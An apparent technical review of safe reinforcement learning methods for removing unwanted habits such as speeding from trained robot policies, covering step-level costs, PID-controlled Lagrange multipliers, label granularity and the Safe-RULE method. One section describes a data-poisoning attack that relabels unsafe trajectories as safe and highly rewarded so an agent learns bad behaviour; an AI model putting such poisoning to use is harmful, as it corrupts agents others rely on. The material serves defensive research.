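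According to Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, one fixed internal direction may not be enough to control a physical quantity. The quantity's future value depends on the actions that follow, and the same change in action has different effects in different states. Easing off the accelerator slows a car on a level road but may not do so on a steep descent. The right direction to push the network's activity therefore generally depends on the state. Even a feature that accurately indicates the current speed might be the wrong one to suppress on some roads.

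Lower readings for a feature also may not mean that the behaviour has changed. The sparse autoencoder stays fixed while the policy changes, so training could lower its readings just by changing how the policy represents the same tendency. TrajAuditor had a similar weakness, since it checked the same values that TrajDeleter altered. Lee and colleagues don't rely on the readings alone, because they also count hallucinations in the robot's behaviour.

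Those counts rely on simple tests. A grasp hallucination, for instance, occurs when the gripper closes without touching the target object. Lee and colleagues needed this step property to label the attempts before they could look for features. A developer who has such a test could also penalise the failing steps directly, without searching the network for a feature that accompanies them. The study doesn't compare the two approaches.

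## Penalising an unwanted behaviour at every step

A test such as "the gripper closed without touching the object" can also supply the training signal itself. The developer starts from the trained policy and repeats these operations:

1. The agent acts in its environment, usually a simulator, with its current policy.
2. A program applies the test at every step and records a cost of 1 if the step property holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward stays as it was.
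3. Two networks learn from the record. The reward critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and the cost critic estimates how much cost will follow.
4. The policy update makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than expected, and less likely if it brings more cost than expected.

All of this comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward while keeping a measure of harm within a limit. Its benchmarks already include speeding. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated robot a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Its cost for height grows with the distance above the threshold, so a developer can also make the cost depend on the size of a violation.

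### Which actions get the blame

The cost critic estimates future costs, so training often discourages actions that do not themselves fail the test. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and every step that begins above it has a cost of 1. At 48 km/h, the car can accelerate, which leads to five steps above the limit, or hold its speed, which leads to none. The policy chooses each action with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the expected future cost is 2.5, so accelerating has a cost advantage of +2.5 and holding has one of −2.5. Training therefore discourages accelerating, even though the car is still within the limit when it starts to accelerate.

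At 55 km/h the car is already speeding. Braking costs 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards, while keeping the same speed costs 5 in total. If the policy again chooses each action half the time, the expected cost is 3 and braking has a cost advantage of −2, so training makes braking more likely even though the step fails the test. A rule that gave every action above the limit the same penalty couldn't distinguish braking from keeping the same speed.

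Policy-gradient methods can use one advantage for the whole trajectory or a separate one for each step:

per trajectory: gradient = E[ A(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

per step: gradient = E[ Σₜ Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes action a more likely in state s. If the car that speeds in 20 of its 1,000 steps has a drive that scores below average, with A(τ) = −1, the first formula pushes down the probabilities of all 1,000 actions equally, while the second pushes down mainly those of the actions that led to speeding.

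When the agent keeps collecting new runs, the two formulas give the same gradient on average, provided the score is the run's total and the per-step advantages are exact. A harmless lane change appears in both good and bad drives, so the updates that encourage and discourage it cancel out. Per-step advantages mostly reduce noise, so training needs fewer runs to find the responsible actions. But when the signal comes from a single fixed trajectory, there are no other runs to cancel the updates, so GiRPO's shared advantage also penalises useful steps. Per-step advantages can also penalise the wrong steps if the cost critic is poorly trained.

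### Setting the price of a violation

How heavily should cost count against reward? If the penalty is too small, the car accepts it and keeps speeding, and if it is too large, the car may hardly move. Safe reinforcement learning usually avoids choosing a fixed penalty by stating a limit instead:

maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward per episode, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, turns this into a single quantity to maximise, J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price: it rises while the cost is over the limit and can fall once the policy has become cautious. In the policy update, each step has the advantage

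A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

where A_R is the reward advantage and A_C the cost advantage. The code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* computes exactly this. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a high price from causing huge changes to the policy.

If accelerating at 48 km/h has a reward advantage of +1, its combined advantage is proportional to 1 − 2.5λ, so training keeps reinforcing speeding until λ exceeds 0.4.

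If nobody can write the test, the same update works with a learned cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) does this by putting A_R − λA_C into PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much one update can change an action's probability.

### From a running total to a PID controller

The traditional rule for the multiplier adds a fraction of the excess cost at each update:

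λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (J_C − d))

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this as integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. The multiplier rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier slowly falls, and the violations return. In most environments of Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move to goals around hazards, they saw either these oscillations or costs that overshot the limit and settled slowly.

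Their remedy comes from thermostats and cruise control, which commonly use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running sum of the excesses, which can't go below 0. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost has fallen. The three gains K set how strongly λ responds to each. With a limit of 10, K_P = 0.01, K_I = 0.001 and no derivative term, the two rules behave as follows:

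| Measured cost | Δ | I | λ, integral only | λ, proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −5 | 25 | 0.025 | 0 |

At the first update, the proportional part contributes 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 and the integral part 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, so the multiplier is 0.22. When the cost falls to 20, the multiplier drops to 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.13, while the integral-only multiplier rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Once the cost reaches the limit, both rules give the same multiplier. If the cost had stayed at 30, the integral-only multiplier would have needed 20 updates to reach 0.4, the value at which the car stops gaining from acceleration, and adding the proportional term would have reduced this to 10.

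The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, possibly before the cost has crossed the limit. If the agent has already learned to speed, this term can overreact at the start. The published algorithm initially sets the previous cost to 0, so a first measurement of 30 counts as a rise of 30. With K_D = 0.01, that would lift the first multiplier from 0.22 to 0.52. Measuring the trained agent's cost beforehand and using it as the initial previous cost would avoid the jump.

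Because λ can change quickly, Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost. Earlier work trained one critic on the two combined, but that critic's estimates become outdated whenever λ changes.

They also show that increasing K_I is a poor substitute for the proportional term. In a task with a four-legged robot, a high integral gain removed the oscillations, but λ swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding proportional control damped most of the oscillations and kept the reward high.

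### How well the controller keeps to a limit

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared both rules, using PPO, as baselines for its own method. The limit was 25 in every task. The first five tasks penalise excessive speed, and the other four penalise entering unsafe areas. The figures are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Task | Return, integral only | Cost, integral only | Return, PID | Cost, PID |
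|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,190 | 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 | 25.5 | 6,417 | 26.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 24.6 | 2,798 | 24.2 |
| Hopper | 607 | 22.6 | 1,579 | 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 64 | 30.5 | 67 | 24.7 |
| CarButton | 0.52 | 25.8 | −1.36 | 32.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.70 | 26.8 | 6.23 | 24.6 |
| PointButton | 9.05 | 24.1 | 1.39 | 24.0 |
| PointGoal | 21.78 | 22.0 | 6.36 | 25.1 |

On the speed-limit tasks, the PID controller kept the cost close to 25 and never earned less reward than the simpler rule, but on the navigation tasks it lost most of the reward. Tuning may partly explain this, since Stooke and colleagues set their gains by hand and did well on similar navigation tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the benchmark that these nine tasks come from, warns that too high a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate and too high a derivative gain makes it react to noise.

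Other comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from the integral-only rule, even after a lot of tuning. In one navigation task, the PID version had a lower average cost (13.72 against 16.65), but the costs in its worst 1% of episodes started at 83 instead of 64. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules using four learning algorithms in two tasks. PID had the lower violation rate during training in seven of the eight comparisons, though the rates still ranged from 45% to 73%. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe-learning methods, including PID, and found none was best across their eight tasks.

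Zhang and colleagues propose a different controller, which estimates disturbances during training. It starts with a target equal to the agent's current cost and lowers that target smoothly towards the limit. This looks useful for repairing a trained agent that starts far above the limit, because forcing the cost down at once can make the multiplier overshoot. In a final test on Swimmer, which has a speed limit, their method had a violation rate of 14%, against 28% for PID.

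A more basic problem for unlearning is that the limit applies to the average total per episode. If each step above the speed limit adds 1 to that total, a limit of 25 permits an average of 25 such steps per episode. The car that speeds in 20 steps out of 1,000 already complies, so λ would stay at 0 and training would not penalise its speeding.

If the limit is set to 0, the excess can never be negative, so the running sum I can only grow, and every accidental violation permanently raises the penalty. The policy may become far more cautious than intended. A developer would probably have to choose a small positive limit and count the remaining violations instead of relying on the average.

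*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It labels each state-action pair as safe or unsafe, and counts a policy as safe only if it picks a safe action in every state where safety is at stake. It uses these step-level labels to preserve a trained agent's safe behaviour on an old task while the agent learns a new one. Unlearning instead has to remove a bad behaviour while preserving everything else.

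### Applying the penalty to a trained policy

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that learned under the constraint from the start. These experiments test the controller, but they provide little evidence about removing a habit an agent has already learned.

*Controlled Unlearning*, a code project by Atomar04, is designed for that case. It fine-tunes an agent trained without constraints, using a two-headed version of PPO, a yes-or-no signal for the behaviour to forget, and a PID-controlled multiplier.

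*OopsieVerse* (2026) tests a fixed penalty, rather than a learned one, on robot arms. The simulator detects damage to objects, and the robot loses reward in proportion to it. One policy had learned to shelve a cereal box by imitation, without any information about damage, and kept pushing towards fragile objects. After reinforcement learning with the penalty, it completed the task safely in 33% of attempts, up from 13%. The other two thirds still failed or caused damage. Because the measure counts only safe completions, it doesn't separate the effect of fewer accidents from that of more completed tasks.

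### Safe-RULE: whole trajectories and single steps

*Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) brings costs into unlearning for offline agents. The unlearning request specifies whole trajectories that an attacker has added to the dataset. The update works on each state-action pair in those trajectories, and the evaluation uses the average cost and reward of complete episodes. Safe-RULE is therefore a form of trajectory unlearning with step-level updates, and it doesn't forget every step at which some property holds.

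Safe-RULE couldn't apply such a test to the data anyway, because the attacker has falsified the labels. For the attack, Jiang and colleagues train a policy to behave badly, record its trajectories, and relabel them with a cost of 0 and a high reward. An agent trained on them learns to treat the bad behaviour as safe and highly rewarded. Safe-RULE assumes that somebody has already identified these trajectories, and treats every step in them as a violation, including any that were harmless.

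The method first corrects the two critics. They continue to learn as usual on clean data. On poisoned pairs, the reward critic's estimate must fall below a reference value, the 30th percentile of its estimates for clean data, and the cost critic's estimate must exceed the cost limit by a margin σ. The training signal weakens once an estimate has passed its reference, so the critics don't drift to extreme values. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the remaining cost loss is ε, the cost critic classifies at most a fraction ε/σ of the poisoned pairs as safe. This bounds the critic's predictions but not the policy's behaviour.

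On clean data, the policy update trains the policy to increase reward and keep predicted costs within the limit. On the poisoned trajectories, it favours actions with a high predicted cost. Jiang and colleagues say this moves the policy away from the poisoned regions. But the loss is computed on the action the policy would choose now, not the attacker's recorded action. If the policy learned to act safely in one of these states, the loss would push it back towards unsafe actions. Like TrajDeleter, Safe-RULE seems to equate forgetting a trajectory with behaving badly in its states. Penalising only the recorded actions would fit the purpose better.

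An adaptive weight strengthens the forgetting part of the loss until the policy's predicted cost in the poisoned states is high enough, and then weakens it. This protected ordinary performance. In AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot has a speed limit, an agent trained with BCQ-Lag lost 23 points of reward with the adaptive weight and 739 with a fixed one.

The experiments cover four tasks, four learning algorithms, three attacks and two amounts of poison (5% and 15% of the data), for a total of 96 combinations. The cost fell in 80 of them and rose in 11, but never to more than 8.5. Reward rose in 60 and fell in 35, so making the robot safer often made it less effective. Safe-RULE took 5.5 to 9.2 minutes, while retraining took 132 to 276.

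The table shows cost and reward in AntVelocity after an attack in which high-cost trajectories made up 5% of the data. Jiang and colleagues also adapted TrajDeleter to account for costs.

| Algorithm | Poisoned agent | TrajDeleter | TrajDeleter with costs | Safe-RULE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 50.8 / 2,985 | 25.5 / 2,965 | 7.7 / 2,786 | 21.4 / 2,962 |
| CPQ | 0.0 / −3,000 | 0.0 / −1,980 | 0.0 / −1,763 | 0.4 / 933 |
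| BEAR-Lag | 101.3 / 544 | 0.0 / 850 | 0.0 / 863 | 5.8 / 2,518 |
| COptiDICE | 108.0 / 2,942 | 0.0 / −485 | 8.9 / 2,647 | 7.3 / 2,416 |

The CPQ results show that a low cost means little without reward. The poisoned agent never broke the speed limit, but its reward of −3,000 shows that it was also failing at its task. Safe-RULE made it useful again while keeping its cost almost at zero. But with BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE, TrajDeleter with costs did about as well as Safe-RULE, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from using a cost signal.

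The comparison also seems to contain a copying error. For one attack on BCQ-Lag in the PointGoal task, the original TrajDeleter and Safe-RULE have identical costs and rewards at both levels of poisoning. The AntVelocity figures aren't duplicated in this way, but the overall ranking of the methods needs confirmation.

### Is this unlearning, or constrained reinforcement learning?

Penalising a trained agent at every step looks like ordinary safe reinforcement learning with a different starting point, even if it is called "forgetting". The strict definition of unlearning supports this objection. *UBA-ORL* (2026), a study of attacks on trajectory deletion, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora both judge unlearning against an agent that never had the deleted data. A step penalty deletes no data, so there is no such agent to match. It also needs new examples of the unwanted behaviour, because the cost critic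 can't learn about speeding from an agent that never speeds.

Defenders can reply that the method repairs an existing agent and has to preserve the rest of its behaviour. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), makes a similar distinction for robot policies. It lists *VLA-Forget* under unlearning because *VLA-Forget* removes unwanted associations from a trained policy, unlike methods that build safety constraints into the learning objective. In a case study, *VLA-Forget* stops a robot from following an instruction to move towards a restricted area near a person's hand, and checks that the robot can still handle objects normally. That is also a test of behaviour, so there is some precedent for calling such repairs "unlearning".

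The first half of the reply is weak because starting from an existing network doesn't make a training method an unlearning method. Safe reinforcement learning methods also repair trained agents to avoid retraining them, and *OopsieVerse* describes its work on pretrained policies as steering and fine-tuning.

Preserving the rest of the behaviour is a better reason for a separate name, but the standard objective doesn't require it. Any policy with a high reward and a low enough cost will do, even if the car now takes different routes and changes lanes at different places. PPO limits how far the policy can move in a single update, but small changes add up over thousands of updates. A developer who wants the car to stay otherwise the same needs a third term:

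J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) − β × E[ difference between the old and new policies in state s, for s in the retain set ]

where β sets the weight of retention. GiRPO has a term of this kind for tasks that it should leave alone.

The retain set can't contain every state where the speed test is negative, because the car at 48 km/h is still within the limit but has to stop accelerating. One option is to retain only the states from which the old policy was expected to incur almost no future cost. On an open road where the car nearly always ends up speeding, this would leave most of its behaviour free to change, while its parking would be protected.

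With such a term, the label "behaviour unlearning", which Yoon and colleagues would accept, seems fair. Testing whether the repair kept the original agent's other habits requires comparing the repaired agent with the original in the retained states. Atomar04's code includes a script that trains a safe agent from scratch. That agent can be used to estimate how much reward is possible within the limit, but not to test what the repair kept, because a new agent would develop habits of its own.

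The label also shouldn't be taken to mean that the agent can no longer speed. The multiplier is part of the training procedure rather than the policy, so further training on reward alone would again give accelerating at 48 km/h an advantage of +1.

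## Why a continuous property of the state may need step-level forgetting

Penalising every step takes a cost signal, a second critic and new experience, so a developer would want to know whether something simpler could remove a habit like speeding. Consider a delivery robot with a speed limit of 10 m/s. It takes ten steps per second, its trajectories last 1,000 steps, and it exceeds the limit in 1% of its steps. The argument for working at the level of the step has three premises:

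1. The robot can speed in any environment, so no single environment contains the problem.
2. In a continuous space, exact states and trajectories almost never recur, so a list of past cases doesn't cover future ones.
3. A label on a whole trajectory also applies to its harmless steps.

If these are true, the forget target has to be a test that works on steps nobody has seen yet, such as "speed is above 10 m/s".

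The first premise is the safest. A robot that forgets one town still speeds in all the others, and a robot that forgets every town, in Ye and colleagues' sense of performing worse there, is no longer useful. A test on single steps can also carry over to new settings. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learned a cost function with one simulated robot and reused it, without new labels, to train another that is much harder to control. In one task, the second robot crossed a boundary in 0.18% of its steps, compared with 0.63% when trained with the true cost, though it also earned less reward (2.00 compared with 2.69). But they had to leave the robot's own velocity and acceleration out of the cost function to make this work, so the result is little evidence about speed.

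The second premise needs a qualification. The simulated robot HalfCheetah receives 17 numbers at each step. Dividing each into ten ranges gives 10¹⁷ combinations, and a dataset of two million steps can contain at most one in 50 billion of these. A new state would therefore almost never match one on a list of speeding states, which is also why exact deletion has been limited to small, finite sets of states. However, a neural network generalises, so training it on listed states will change its behaviour in similar ones. The developer doesn't choose which states the network treats as similar, so the robot might learn to slow down in similar places or postures instead of at similar speeds.

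### How many trajectories stay clean

The third premise depends on how often the robot speeds and how those steps are spread out. Suppose first that each step has a 1% chance of being above the limit, independently of the others. The chance that a 1,000-step trajectory has no speeding steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A developer who sorts trajectories into a forget set and a retain set will have almost nothing to retain. The average trajectory in the forget set has 10 speeding steps and 990 harmless ones, so the robot should keep about 99% of the behaviour in it.

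Cutting trajectories into shorter segments helps only somewhat. In this table, an evaluator rejects a segment if any of its steps exceeds the limit.

| Segment length | Clean segments | Harmless share of steps in rejected segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.0% |

Even when segments are ten steps long, most steps in the rejected ones are harmless. The labels are still useful because a learner can compare rejected segments with accepted ones. Chirra and colleagues do this by copying each segment's label to all its steps and training a classifier on the labeled steps. With enough data, the classifier treats a step as unsafe if it occurs more often in rejected segments than in accepted ones.

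The classifier will treat a harmless step unrelated to speeding as safe only if the other steps in its segment are all clean more than half the time. This requires 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ > 0.5, where n is the segment length, which holds for segments of up to 69 steps. With longer segments, the classifier would treat ordinary driving as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, given sufficient feedback, their method never underestimates the true cost, and that the error is guaranteed to be zero only when a segment is a single step. Overestimating the cost is reassuring for safety, but in unlearning it leads to over-unlearning.

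*The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives a more general reason. A learner that sees only outcomes can judge a step only by whether the outcomes differ when the step differs. The chance of a clean trajectory is 0 if the robot speeds at step 500 and only 0.00004 if it doesn't, so the learner has hardly any difference to learn from.

### When speeding comes in bursts

Independence between steps is a poor assumption for speed. A robot that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 0.4 seconds, or four steps, to slow from 12 m/s to the limit, so a robot that speeds at one step usually speeds at several.

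Suppose that speeding comes in bursts of 100 steps, at the same overall rate of 1%. Trajectories still average 10 speeding steps, so there is one burst for every ten trajectories, and about 90% of trajectories are clean. A rejected trajectory still has 900 harmless steps, but there are 9,000 in clean trajectories for every 900 in rejected ones, so the classifier would get most ordinary driving right. With bursts of ten steps, only about 37% of trajectories are clean, and the classifier would again get ordinary driving wrong.

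So the third premise is weak when speeding is rare but sustained. Some errors would remain even then. Hard braking happens mostly just after speeding, so it would appear mainly in rejected trajectories, and the classifier might make the especially serious mistake of learning that braking is unsafe.

The robots in the usual benchmark don't fit either case, because they speed nearly all the time. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents trained without a constraint broke the speed limit in episodes of up to 1,000 steps: about 958 times for the four-legged Ant, 919 for HalfCheetah and 903 for the two-legged Walker2d. This is partly by design, since in the version Chirra and colleagues describe, the limit is half the top speed of a trained agent. For such a robot, few of the steps in a rejected trajectory are harmless,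 so the third premise matters less. But there are probably no clean trajectories, so the developer has to get examples of slow movement from somewhere else.

### Can labels on whole trajectories teach a step rule?

A critic could reply that trajectory labels suffice if the data are varied enough. Every rejected trajectory would contain speeding, but each kind of harmless step would also appear in accepted trajectories, so a learner could distinguish speeding from the harmless steps.

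The experiments of Chirra and colleagues support this reply. They labelled each 1,000-step episode of three speed-limited robots only by whether the robot had ever broken the limit. Between about 1,900 and 4,200 labelled episodes were enough to learn a cost for each step, which the agent then used as it would a known cost. The table compares the results with training on the true cost and with two other methods, SDM and SIM. These push the agent towards episodes labelled good and away from episodes labelled bad, without first learning which steps were at fault. SIM also counts reward when deciding which episodes are good. Each cell gives the return and the share of steps above the limit.

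| | True cost at every step | Step cost learned from episode labels | SDM | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 / 0.42% | 2,113 / 0.06% | 3,032 / 59.4% | 257 / 0.0% |
| Hopper | 1,705 / 0.19% | 1,409 / 0.29% | 1,098 / 0.0% | 990 / 0.0% |
| Walker2d | 2,947 / 0.16% | 2,783 / 0.05% | 2,196 / 1.58% | 993 / 0.0% |

With the learned cost, speeding stayed below 0.3% of steps. Returns were 6% to 24% lower than with the true cost, but this comparison favors the true cost, because its column shows the best of several runs and the others show averages.

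SDM and SIM did worse, even though they received a label for every episode. In HalfCheetah, one kept speeding and the other hardly moved. These methods differ from the learned cost in more than granularity, so the table doesn't show that granularity caused the gap. Still, the results suggest that labels don't have to be as fine-grained as updates. Whole-episode labels can be good enough if the method turns them into a signal for each step before it changes the policy.

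This worked even though long trajectories are so rarely clean, presumably because the agents started untrained and were too slow to break the limit, so the first episodes would have supplied plenty of clean examples. In the same study's driving simulator, the untrained driver was so unsafe that an evaluator would have rejected every long segment, and Chirra and colleagues had to use labels for single steps. Unlearning resembles the driving case because it starts with an agent that already has the unwanted behavior. Recordings from an earlier, slower version of the agent might help, if the developer kept any.

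*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) varied the spacing of labels directly. Its network resembles the one Low and Kumar used for hidden rules. If a step lowers the estimated chance that no violation has occurred yet from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, that step's cost is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Each label indicates whether the number of speeding steps so far has exceeded 25. The table gives return and cost. Cost here is the number of speeding steps per episode, which should be at most 25.

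| | True step cost, PID | Label every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,285 / 12.8 | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,767 / 14.3 | 2,803 / 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 3.6 | 2,086 / 21.3 | 2,131 / 28.3 | 1,991 / 22.6 |
| Hopper | 1,357 / 12.7 | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,505 / 24.5 | 1,502 / 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 2,563 / 14.0 | 1,657 / 22.6 | 1,398 / 29.6 | 1,380 / 28.0 |

Wider spacing clearly hurt Walker2d, while Ant did slightly better with it. All three settings used 1,000 labelled episodes, so wider spacing also meant fewer labels in total. With 5,000 labelled episodes and a single label at the end of each, Ant stayed within the limit at 16.6, but HalfCheetah averaged 50.8 and varied widely between runs. Finer labels help on some robots, but the table does not support a general rule that labels must be step-level.

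The labels in this study also allow up to 25 speeding steps per trajectory. If the delivery robot's violations are independent, more than 99.99% of its trajectories would pass under this rule, so a learner could hardly tell from the labels that the robot speeds.

What a label contains may matter more than how much of the trajectory it covers. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) compares yes-or-no labels with labels that give the total reward of a segment. For yes-or-no labels, its bounds on the reward lost during learning contain the factor

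exp( H × r_max / 2m )

where H is the number of steps, r_max the largest possible reward for a step, and m the number of segments. With ten steps and rewards of up to 1, the factor is about 148 for one segment and 2.7 for five. When the labels give totals, dividing the episode further hardly helps. This suggests that the number of speeding steps in a trajectory could be nearly as useful as a label on each step. But the result concerns rewards in tasks small enough for a table, and *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) points out that tables become impractical in large or continuous spaces. And anyone who can count the speeding steps has already applied the test to each of them.

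Work on language models that solve mathematics problems is divided too. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that labelling each step of a solution worked better than labelling the outcome at every amount of data tested. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained only on outcomes came close to step-level feedback, but predicts that the two will agree more in mathematics than in other domains.

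These experiments train policies to respect a limit, or models to judge solutions. None tests unlearning by removing a habit from a trained policy and then checking what else has changed. *UBA-ORL* reviews earlier unlearning methods for reinforcement learning and lists one for environments and one for trajectories, but none for steps. The case for step-level forgetting therefore rests on reasoning and on results from a neighbouring field.

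For speed, the dispute over labels matters little in practice, because a simulator computes the robot's speed at every step and can easily apply the test. Coarse labels are mainly useful when nobody can write the test. Low and colleagues give the example of a car leaving its lane to avoid a pothole, which may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed or in bad weather.

### When the failing step is not at fault

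A correct test can still point to the wrong action. Suppose the robot has to be stationary when it reaches a crossing. Braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

If the robot starts to brake only 30 metres away, it reaches the crossing at 10 m/s and needs another 10 metres and two seconds to stop. At ten steps per second, 20 steps fail the test, and the robot is braking as hard as it can in all of them. The mistake lies in the half-second before it began to brake, when it drove from 40 to 30 metres from the crossing, but none of those five steps fails the test.

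A uniform penalty on failing steps would discourage this braking but not the earlier mistake. A cost critic should predict cost at the earlier steps too, but this may not work well when failures are rare in a fixed dataset. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) studies recordings in which a monitor stops an episode at the first unsafe step, so that only this step has a cost. In a highway simulator, a critic trained on these labels predicted almost no cost in other states, even when the car was already dangerously close to another car.

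Their remedy spreads the cost back over earlier steps. A second network reads each episode from the start and predicts, after every step, whether it will end in a violation. A step's cost is the change in this prediction. If the predictions after four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, and the episode does end in a violation, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.3. The last cost includes the remaining 0.1, so the total is still 1. Because the totals stay the same, so do the best policy and the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. Across highway driving and robot arm tasks, violations fell roughly fivefold without a significant loss of reward.

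So a label on the failing step, though as fine-grained as a label can be, was less useful than a signal spread over the steps before it. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the spread signal identifies risky situations, not the actions that cause harm. In the crossing example, the robot might receive a cost for approaching at 20 m/s whether or not it is about to brake.

A developer who knows the robot's brakes can instead account for the delay in the test. The condition "speed² / (2 × 5) is greater than the distance to the crossing" becomes true as soon as the robot can no longer stop in time. This condition uses only the current state, so it is still a step property, but it requires an accurate figure for braking, which may change with the load or a wet road.

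### Limits on an episode's total

Some limits apply to the number of steps of a certain kind in a trajectory. If the robot may exceed 10 m/s in at most 25 steps per trajectory, a step at 11 m/s is acceptable as the third such step but not as the 26th. The speed, position and action can be identical in both, so a test on the current state can't distinguish them, and the target of unlearning seems to be the trajectory.

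Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this kind of limit into a step property by adding the remaining allowance to the state. Without discounting, the rule is

z₀ = d,  zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

where d is the allowance for the episode and cₜ the cost of step t. For the robot, z starts at 25 and falls by 1 whenever it speeds. Costs are never negative, so z can't recover, and the total exceeds the limit exactly when z falls below 0 at some step. From then on, the agent receives a large penalty instead of its normal reward.

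The agent also needs to see z. Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed z from the agent's input in a task where the agent balances a double pendulum. The agent became too cautious, left much of its allowance unused and did worse at the task. Removing z made little difference in a simpler pendulum task where episodes started from nearly the same position, probably because the agent had used about the same amount of its allowance by the same point in each episode.

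The double pendulum also shows why an average limit can be misleading. Two methods that constrain the average cost met the limit because low costs from some starting positions offset high costs from others. After an unlearning request, the robot could likewise keep speeding on certain routes and offset this by going slower on others.

A trained policy has no input for z, so the developer would have to add one before the repair. Setting the new input's weights to 0 would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged at the start. But Sootla and colleagues warn that a larger state can make learning less efficient.

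Adding memory also weakens the argument for step-level forgetting in one respect. With enough memory, any rule about the trajectory so far becomes a rule about the current step, as with the automata that track forbidden sequences. Almost every target would then "need" step-level forgetting, so the claim is informative only if the target can be tested from the current state or a short summary of the past. Speed can be tested from the current state alone, a total requires one stored number, and the microwave case requires only the task description, which the agent already sees.

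### Just under the limit

A yes-or-no test passes 9.99 m/s and fails 10.01 m/s, although nobody watching the robot could tell them apart. If the robot earns reward for arriving early, it does best by driving as close to the limit as it can. Its actual speed will vary a little around its target. If this variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, a robot that aims for 10 m/s breaks the limit in half its steps. Aiming for 9.8 m/s reduces this to about 2.3%, and aiming for 9.7 m/s to about 0.13%.

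One remedy is to train with a limit of 9.7 m/s and check against 10 m/s. Stooke and colleagues note that constraints may include such a safety margin. The checks should still count steps. If the remaining 0.13% of steps over the limit occurred independently, only about a quarter of 1,000-step trajectories would have no violations, and an evaluator who looked only at whole trajectories would conclude that the repair had mostly failed.

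Behaviour near the limit may also explain why widely spaced labels hurt performance most in Walker2d. Low and colleagues suggest that a high-performing Walker2d agent often operates close to the limit, where a small error in assigning cost noticeably changes the policy. Their network's predictions for Walker2d were also most scattered near the limit.

Another drawback of a yes-or-no cost is that it is the same for a step at 15 m/s as for one at 10.01 m/s. The developer could instead use the excess speed as the cost, which would be 5 for the first step and 0.01 for the second. This would give a robot at 15 m/s a stronger incentive to slow down. But 500 steps at 10.01 m/s would then have the same total cost as one step at 15 m/s, so a small total would no longer mean that speeding is rare.

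The penalty also has a threshold, but in the average cost rather than the speed. Yu and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for the multiplier is 0 when the average cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. Gradual updates soften this jump, but the cost can still swing around the limit while the policy changes. With the standard method, the Ant's average cost was above the limit in 38.7% of logged training updates. Their own method, which can start to penalise before the average reaches the limit, reduced this to 6.7%. Because of these swings, the result of a repair depends partly on when the developer stops training.

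The retain set also needs a margin, because the robot has to stop accelerating before it reaches the limit. A developer could leave the steps between 9.7 and 10 m/s out of both the forget set and the retain set, so that the policy can change at the speeds where change is most needed.

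## The levels compared: precision, side effects, cost and proof

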